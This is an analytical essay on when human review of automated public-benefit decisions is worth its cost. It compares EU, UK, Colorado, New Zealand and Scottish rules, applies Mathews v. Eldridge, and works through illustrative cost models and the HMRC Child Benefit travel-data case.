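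Lund also has to discover the mistake. Colorado's notice has to describe the decision and the software's role, but it doesn't have to include the wage figure. She may need to request the data, notice the old job, have the record corrected and then ask for a review. The Act itself sets no deadline for that review, and none of these rules requires the agency to keep the flat empty in the meantime. If she wins after someone else has moved in, she may get only a place in the queue.

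### When is a signature meaningful?

In the EU and Britain, the right to human intervention applies only when a decision is solely automated, so an agency no longer has to offer it after adding an official whose involvement counts as meaningful. That official may still make the same mistake as the software. Lund could then have fewer data protection rights than if nobody had looked at her case, although she would keep any right to a review under housing law.

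European regulators said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar test to Uber, which had dismissed several drivers for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

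The British Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (using data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and could use them to rule out token signatures or to approve a weak form of review.

Colorado defines human review in the most detail. The reviewer must have training and the power to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". They must also know the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced the result. An Australian aged-care delegate would not meet the requirement for power over the decision. Michigan's investigators might not have met the evidence requirement when they relied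 on averaged wages instead of weekly pay records.

Colorado's Act, unlike European law, still covers a decision that software materially influenced when a human signs it. But the Act excludes tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review. Suppose a language model summarises Lund's file and leaves out her letter about losing her job, and an official refuses her after reading the summary. The agency could argue that the Act doesn't apply because the tool produced no score or recommendation, even though the omission caused the refusal.

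A reviewer's job description doesn't establish whether the review is real. If Lund's official signs 300 refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours, each gets 90 seconds, which is probably too little time to read a file. Software logs could show whether the official opened the file, but not whether the official would notice a mistake. An agency could test this by mixing closed cases with known errors into the official's work and stopping the resulting decisions before they affected anyone. This test would provide better evidence than a training certificate of whether reviewers default to the software.

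### The arguments over loosening the rules

British ministers argued that the old restrictions were unclear and discouraged organisations from using automation that would benefit the public. Allowing automation openly also gives an agency less reason to hire someone to sign off on results they can't check. Opponents such as the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, replied that the Act weakens people's protection and leaves them to challenge harmful decisions themselves.

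Experiments give little reason to think that a compulsory reviewer will correct more mistakes than they introduce, so removing a general ban may reduce accuracy less than opponents fear. But many people will not use rights that depend on a request, as in Michigan, where people did not appeal most of the wrong fraud findings. A government that stops requiring review before decisions therefore has more reason to check a sample of them afterwards.

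The EU postponed its rules mainly for practical reasons. According to the omnibus, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the relevant standards by October 2026. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presents the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the wider simplification programme as a rollback of protections. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) objects instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

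Missing standards are a good reason to delay detailed technical requirements, but a weaker reason to delay the duty to give overseers training and authority, which an agency could meet without a European standard. Until December 2027, people refused a public benefit will have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

In Colorado, the dispute has moved from the statute to its implementing rules. The attorney general published a first draft in August and an interim draft in October, with final rules due by 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* and later comments on the draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the interim draft go beyond the statute and are unworkable.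 The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the obligations, and an estimate of compliance costs. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

The federal government has pressed states to regulate AI less. A presidential order criticised Colorado's 2024 law as excessive, and Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration still cited the law in a new proposal in July, after Colorado had repealed it. The administration objected mostly to the ban on algorithmic discrimination. Human review has attracted less opposition, and the Chamber even suggested that, if Colorado staged its deadlines, the duty to provide human review could be among the first to apply.

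The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough to pay a lawyer working 40% of full time to write the rules. It expected complaints to add little work. Individuals can't sue under the Act. If an agency refuses Lund a meaningful review in January, she can complain to the attorney general, whose office must usually give the agency 60 days to fix the violation before taking action.

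## Where is a human check worth its cost?

Most laws on automated decisions leave agencies to choose which cases an official sees before a decision takes effect. US courts have weighed similar choices for 50 years, using a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that test, a court considers what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the public. An agency can quantify the same three factors to work out which decisions an official should review.

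### A hearing before or after payments stop

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he had recovered. It gave him its reasons and let him reply in writing before his payments stopped. He could ask for a hearing afterwards, but a decision would have taken more than a year. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped, as *Goldberg v. Kelly* had required for welfare.

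The Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and anyone who eventually won would get back pay, so his interest was in having an income while he waited. Most decisions rested on written medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Hearings would also cost money, and if payments continued until the hearing, most people would ask for one.

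Back pay would not have undone the harm the wait caused Eldridge. Justice Brennan, dissenting, wrote that a lender had foreclosed on the family's home, their furniture had been repossessed, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Of the people who appealed after an unsuccessful internal reconsideration, 58.6 per cent won. Reversals came to 12.2 per cent of all denials, or 3.3 per cent excluding those made at reconsideration, which typically took two months. The Court gave these figures limited weight, partly because people could submit new evidence at any stage.

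### What one review is worth

Suppose an algorithm has refused an application, and the agency is deciding whether an official should look at it before the letter goes out. The expected value of that review is:

*e*·*c*·*h* − (1 − *e*)·*f*·*g* − *k* − *d*

The first part is the expected harm the reviewer prevents, and the second is the expected harm the reviewer causes by overturning correct refusals. All values in this table are invented.

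| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Chance that the refusal is wrong | Varies |
| *c* | Share of wrong refusals the reviewer corrects | 40% |
| *h* | Harm of a wrong refusal | $5,000 |
| *f* | Share of right refusals the reviewer spoils | 2% |
| *g* | Harm of a wrong award | $2,000 |
| *k* | Staff cost of the review | $60 |
| *d* | Cost of the delay | $30 |

If 8 per cent of refusals are wrong, a review prevents $160 of harm on average, causes about $37 of harm and costs $90 in staff time and delay, for a net gain of $33. At an error rate of 25 per cent the average net gain is $380, but at 3 per cent the average net loss is $69. Review breaks even when about 6.4 per cent of refusals are wrong.

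A cheaper review may be worse value, because *c* depends on *k*. If the agency pays $10 for a glance at the file and the reviewer then corrects only 5 per cent of wrong refusals, the break-even error rate rises to about 28 per cent. Poor reviewers also raise the break-even rate. If reviewers performed at the same rates as caseworkers in Los Angeles did when a chatbot advised them, the original $60 review would break even only if 43 per cent of refusals were wrong.

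The staff cost should also include reviewers' training and software. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that existing research does not show which form of oversight suits benefits programs, so an agency has to measure *c* and *f* for its own staff.

The error rate, *e*, is harder to find out. With the invented costs, each review would lose $63 at the 3.3 per cent rate from Eldridge's case, gain $119 at the 12.2 per cent rate, and gain more than $1,000 at the 58.6 per cent rate. None of these is the true error rate, because they include only mistakes that someone challenged.

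The value of *h* depends on what would happen without the review. If a prompt appeal would restore the money, an early review prevents only the hardship of waiting. If the person would never appeal, it prevents the loss of the whole benefit.

### When the place comes from someone else

The $5,000 figure assumes that an award to one person takes nothing from anyone else, as with a benefit guaranteed by law. If the budget is fixed, correcting a wrong refusal displaces whoever would have had the last place. If that person loses care worth $3,500, the correction prevents a net harm of only $1,500. A wrong award displaces the same person, and if the care is worth $1,500 to the wrong recipient, *g* is still $2,000 ($3,500 minus $1,500).

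| Share of refusals that are wrong | Value of a review, guaranteed benefit | Value of a review, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$69 | −$111 |
| 8% | $33 | −$79 |
| 25% | $380 | $30 |

With the fixed budget, review breaks even only when about 20 per cent of refusals are wrong. If the two people have almost equal claims, *h* is close to zero and review wastes money even if the reviewer catches every mistake. The reviewer's wages may also come out of the care budget, which would leave less money for care. The US Supreme Court similarly warned that the cost of protecting people who will probably lose may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

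### Rare cases and small errors that repeat

The sum leaves out the value of being heard and of having an official who can answer for the result. It also counts a dollar lost by a poor applicant the same as a dollar lost by the treasury. An agency could choose figures for these, but it would be making a moral judgment, and it should publish the figures it chose.

An average error rate also hides how often decisions are wrong in unusual cases. The Court said that procedures should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and the refusals in Ruth Harmer's programme may be accurate in general. But most decisions could be wrong for applicants whose only carer is about to move abroad. The agency therefore needs separate error rates for different kinds of case, or someone who can recognise the exceptions.

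Weighing the cost of a check against its benefit one decision at a time could easily miss a fault that Carney describes. Australia's benefits computers misapplied the law on earnings from a period that overlapped two payment fortnights, producing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Many of these built up from small errors over a long time. An official would not spend $60 to check a payment that might be $10 out, but over ten years of fortnightly payments that error would add up to $2,600 for one person.

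Carney opposes varying the protection given to welfare decisions according to how risky they seem. When the same faulty rule determines every payment, the agency should compare the cost of testing the rule once with the harm to everyone it covers.

The best time for that test is before launch, when Carney accepts that safeguards could prevent the most harm. But he doubts that governments will use them well, because the government both proposes the system and largely controls what the public hears about it. Consultation with users often becomes a token exercise to approve a plan already made. An independent public hearing, like the one a developer might need for planning approval, would probably protect people, but Carney says it has never been a serious option, partly because of the cost and delay.

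Carney also rejects relying on complaints. Few people make them, and Robodebt reached 20,000 new debts a week. At that rate, it would create about 260,000 debts before an audit at three months. He wants a regulator with enforcement powers, and oversight that does not depend on complaints to find harm.

His argument is a reason to distrust an estimate of *e* that comes only from the department that wants to launch the system. But it concerns checks on whole systems, so it does not show that officials would review individual cases badly.

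### A limited number of overrides

An agency could let staff override the algorithm a limited number of times. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has *K* overrides over *T* periods. In each period, two households arrive and there is one place. The default rule gives it to the household in greater need, but the other household might benefit more. The caseworker sees the difference in benefit and decides whether to use an override now or save it.

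The best policy is to override when the gain today is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. If *V*(τ, *k*) is the most total benefit the caseworker can expect with τ periods and *k* overrides left, that threshold is:

*V*(τ − 1, *k*) − *V*(τ − 1, *k* − 1)

A hypothetical caseworker can override the default once over two days. On half of all days the default is best, and on the other half an override would gain $1,000. Saving the override for tomorrow is worth $500 on average, so the caseworker uses it today if it would gain $1,000, which is half the time.

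Now suppose nine out of ten worthwhile overrides gain only $400, and the tenth gains $6,400. The average gain is still $1,000 and the threshold is still $500, but the caseworker now does not override the $400 cases and uses the override today only 5 per cent of the time.

Multiplying all the gains by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten, so both percentages would stay the same. Pokharel, Das and Fowler prove this, their paper's main result, for a broad class of distributions and any number of periods and overrides. How often the ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. The caseworker should save overrides when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use them earlier and more routinely when most gains are similar.

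The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there chose between emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing, with no official scoring rule to override. The researchers therefore trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to recover the usual pattern of their decisions, and counted departures from it as overrides.

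Caseworkers seemed to respond to vacancies. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the usual pattern were 19 per cent lower. The odds of departing from the pattern in either direction were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and 41 per cent lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

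The early use of overrides matches what the model predicts when gains are fairly similar. But Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could also explain it. For example, households that wait over the weekend may be in worse shape by Monday. The records also do not show the gains, and some apparent overrides may be mistakes by the decision tree.

A more basic limit of the model as a guide to policy is that its caseworker knows the exact gain from each override and never makes things worse, so *f* is zero. Real reviewers sometimes replace right decisions with wrong ones. A strict quota would also treat similar applicants differently depending on the date, because a caseworker with one override left has more reason to save it in January than in the last week of December. An agency could avoid this by giving staff a standard for when to override, instead of a quota,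 and checking whether they follow it.

### Automatic approval in Scotland

Social Security Scotland, which runs Scotland's own benefits, automates only decisions that favour the applicant. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, software checks each application for Scottish Child Payment, a benefit for low-income families, and approves those that meet the criteria. A case worker assesses the rest.

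This design protects against wrong denials. Staff review only the applications the software would have refused, so nobody else has to wait. However, the software can still make wrong awards, because no official checks an approval based on out-of-date information.

The design also misses people who never apply. Families who already get Scottish Child Payment can receive two of the Best Start Grants, which help with the costs of young children, without applying. The software does nothing for other families, who have to apply. If they don't, nobody refuses them anything, so no case reaches a case worker.

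Automatic approval has not made the whole process instant. Social Security Scotland's *Scottish Child Payment to September 2025* gives a median processing time of 15 working days for the six months from April, up from 11 in the previous financial year, according to its *Scottish Child Payment to March 2025* (2025). The agency approved 71 per cent of applications in those six months. Even if all the applications it did not approve took longer than the median, about three in ten approvals must have taken at least 15 working days.

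An outsider would need to know how long refused applicants wait to estimate *d*. Social Security Scotland published this figure in May 2026 at the request of Audit Scotland, the public spending watchdog, but does not plan to release it routinely (*Scottish Child Payment statistics to 31 March 2026*, 2026).

Automatic payments are popular with the people who receive them. In Social Security Scotland's *Client experiences of automatic payments summary report 2024* (2024), 92 per cent wanted more benefits to work this way. But the survey covered only people the system had paid, so it provides little evidence about the families the system misses.

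### New Zealand's standard

New Zealand allows automated refusals but sets conditions for them. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* sets out the Ministry of Social Development's rules, last reviewed in 2026. Before automating a decision, the ministry must test its accuracy and weigh the gain in efficiency against the cost and the effect on people. If it cannot sufficiently reduce bias, it must include "substantial human involvement" in the process.

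Anyone can challenge an automated decision, and reviewers must have the power to correct it and to look beyond the automated part. This last power would help Harmer, because a reviewer could consider her daughter's departure, which the form left out. The ministry must also monitor results in proportion to the risk and check at least every three years that each system still meets the standard.

These rules address wrong denials and bias, but they depend on people appealing and on managers acting. If monitoring finds a fault, the manager responsible for the system may accept the risk and keep it running until the fault is fixed. The chief executive can also approve exceptions to the standard.

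Adding a person can also weaken protection. Under the standard, a decision with substantial human involvement is no longer automated, so its rules on explanation and appeal no longer apply. The standard doesn't define "substantial", which could create the same problem as a token signature under European law. The ministry could prevent this by keeping the same appeal rights for decisions in which software played a major part.

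### Sending selected cases to a person

Escalation can make review worthwhile when checking every refusal would be too expensive. Suppose 3 per cent of 10,000 refusals are wrong. Under the invented costs for a guaranteed benefit, reviewing all 10,000 would produce a net loss of about $688,000. If nurses instead escalate 500 doubtful cases, and 25 per cent of those are wrong, reviewing only those 500 would produce a net gain of $190,000.

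But the reviewers would correct only 50 of the 300 wrong refusals. They would miss another 75 that nurses escalated, and the remaining 175 would never reach them. Escalation fails when staff do not recognise an unusual case, have no time to refer it, or send it to a specialist who lacks the power to change the result. If staff escalate too many cases, those cases wait in a second queue for the specialist.

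The UK tax authority, HMRC, matched Child Benefit records against airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks. In a 2024 pilot, staff checked payroll records early in the process for signs that a claimant was working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to many more eligible families after it removed that check from the first rollout, which began in August 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

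HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries when it rolled out its use of travel data to check Child Benefit claims. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that HMRC confirmed claimants were ineligible in 38 per cent of the matches it investigated, down from 54 per cent in the pilot. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that more than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning. Some people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through the Republic of Ireland, so the data showed only their outward journey.

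The payroll check required judgment, so it was unsuitable for the project's temporary staff, and HMRC moved it to the end of the enquiry. Suppose doing it early would have cost £10 a case and spared half of the 8,000 claimants a wrongful suspension. Checking all 23,794 cases would have cost about £238,000, or £60 for each claimant spared. The check would have been worth it if a wrongful suspension does more than £60 of harm, unless the check also cleared many people who were no longer eligible.

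HMRC changed its letters and questionnaires at the same time, so the missing check may not explain the whole fall from 54 to 38 per cent. The rollout saved £60 million, but HMRC could probably have kept most of that saving while suspending fewer eligible families.

### Logged overrides and random checks

An agency that allows overrides can require staff to record what they changed and why. This log does not prevent mistakes by itself, but it helps auditors find unjustified awards and repeated corrections that suggest a bad rule. Without such a log, the researchers in St. Louis had to reconstruct overrides with a decision tree.

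Logs don't adequately explain overrides when staff can choose a reason as vague as the "other" code in American organ allocation. They also omit cases where officials should have overridden the algorithm but didn't. If recording an override takes ten minutes while agreeing takes one click, busy staff will have a reason to agree.

Random checks of refusals and approvals cover those missed cases, and they provide the estimate of *e* that the calculation needs.

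The sample must be large enough to show whether the error rate is above the break-even point, here 6.4 per cent. If reviewers check 400 refusals and find 8 per cent wrong, the margin of error is nearly three percentage points, so the true rate could be above or below that point. If they checked 1,600 and found the same rate, the whole range of likely values would be above it. Even then, random checks can miss rare faults and may help only a few of the people wrongly refused.

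### Payment while people appeal

An agency that cannot prevent a mistake can still reduce the harm from it. In Scotland, someone challenging a decision to cut or stop a disability payment can receive Short-term Assistance, which replaces the lost money during the challenge. mygov.scot's *What Short-term Assistance is* says that people keep any assistance they were entitled to, even if they lose the challenge. This assistance would have protected someone like Eldridge from losing his home while he waited.

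Continuing payments during an appeal makes wrong cuts less harmful but not less common, and it costs the government money when the original decision was right. Suppose an appeal takes 20 weeks, the cut was $100 a week, and 60 per cent of appeals succeed. The government owed the winners their $2,000 anyway, so the only added cost is the $2,000 paid to each of the 40 per cent who lose, an average of $800 per appeal. Part of the Supreme Court's worry in 1976 was that the promise of continued payment would attract weaker appeals. If that lowered the success rate to 20 per cent, the average cost would rise to $1,600.

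Continued payment starts only on the day a claimant challenges the decision. *Jam today?*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group, warns that some people can be worse off in the long run if they take it. An agency that offers continued payment should therefore tell each person how it would affect their total income.

New applicants such as Harmer get nothing from this kind of scheme. Her agency could instead give them provisional hours of care until an official had considered the new facts. Those hours would come from the same limited budget, so the agency would have to reserve them for people who could not safely wait.
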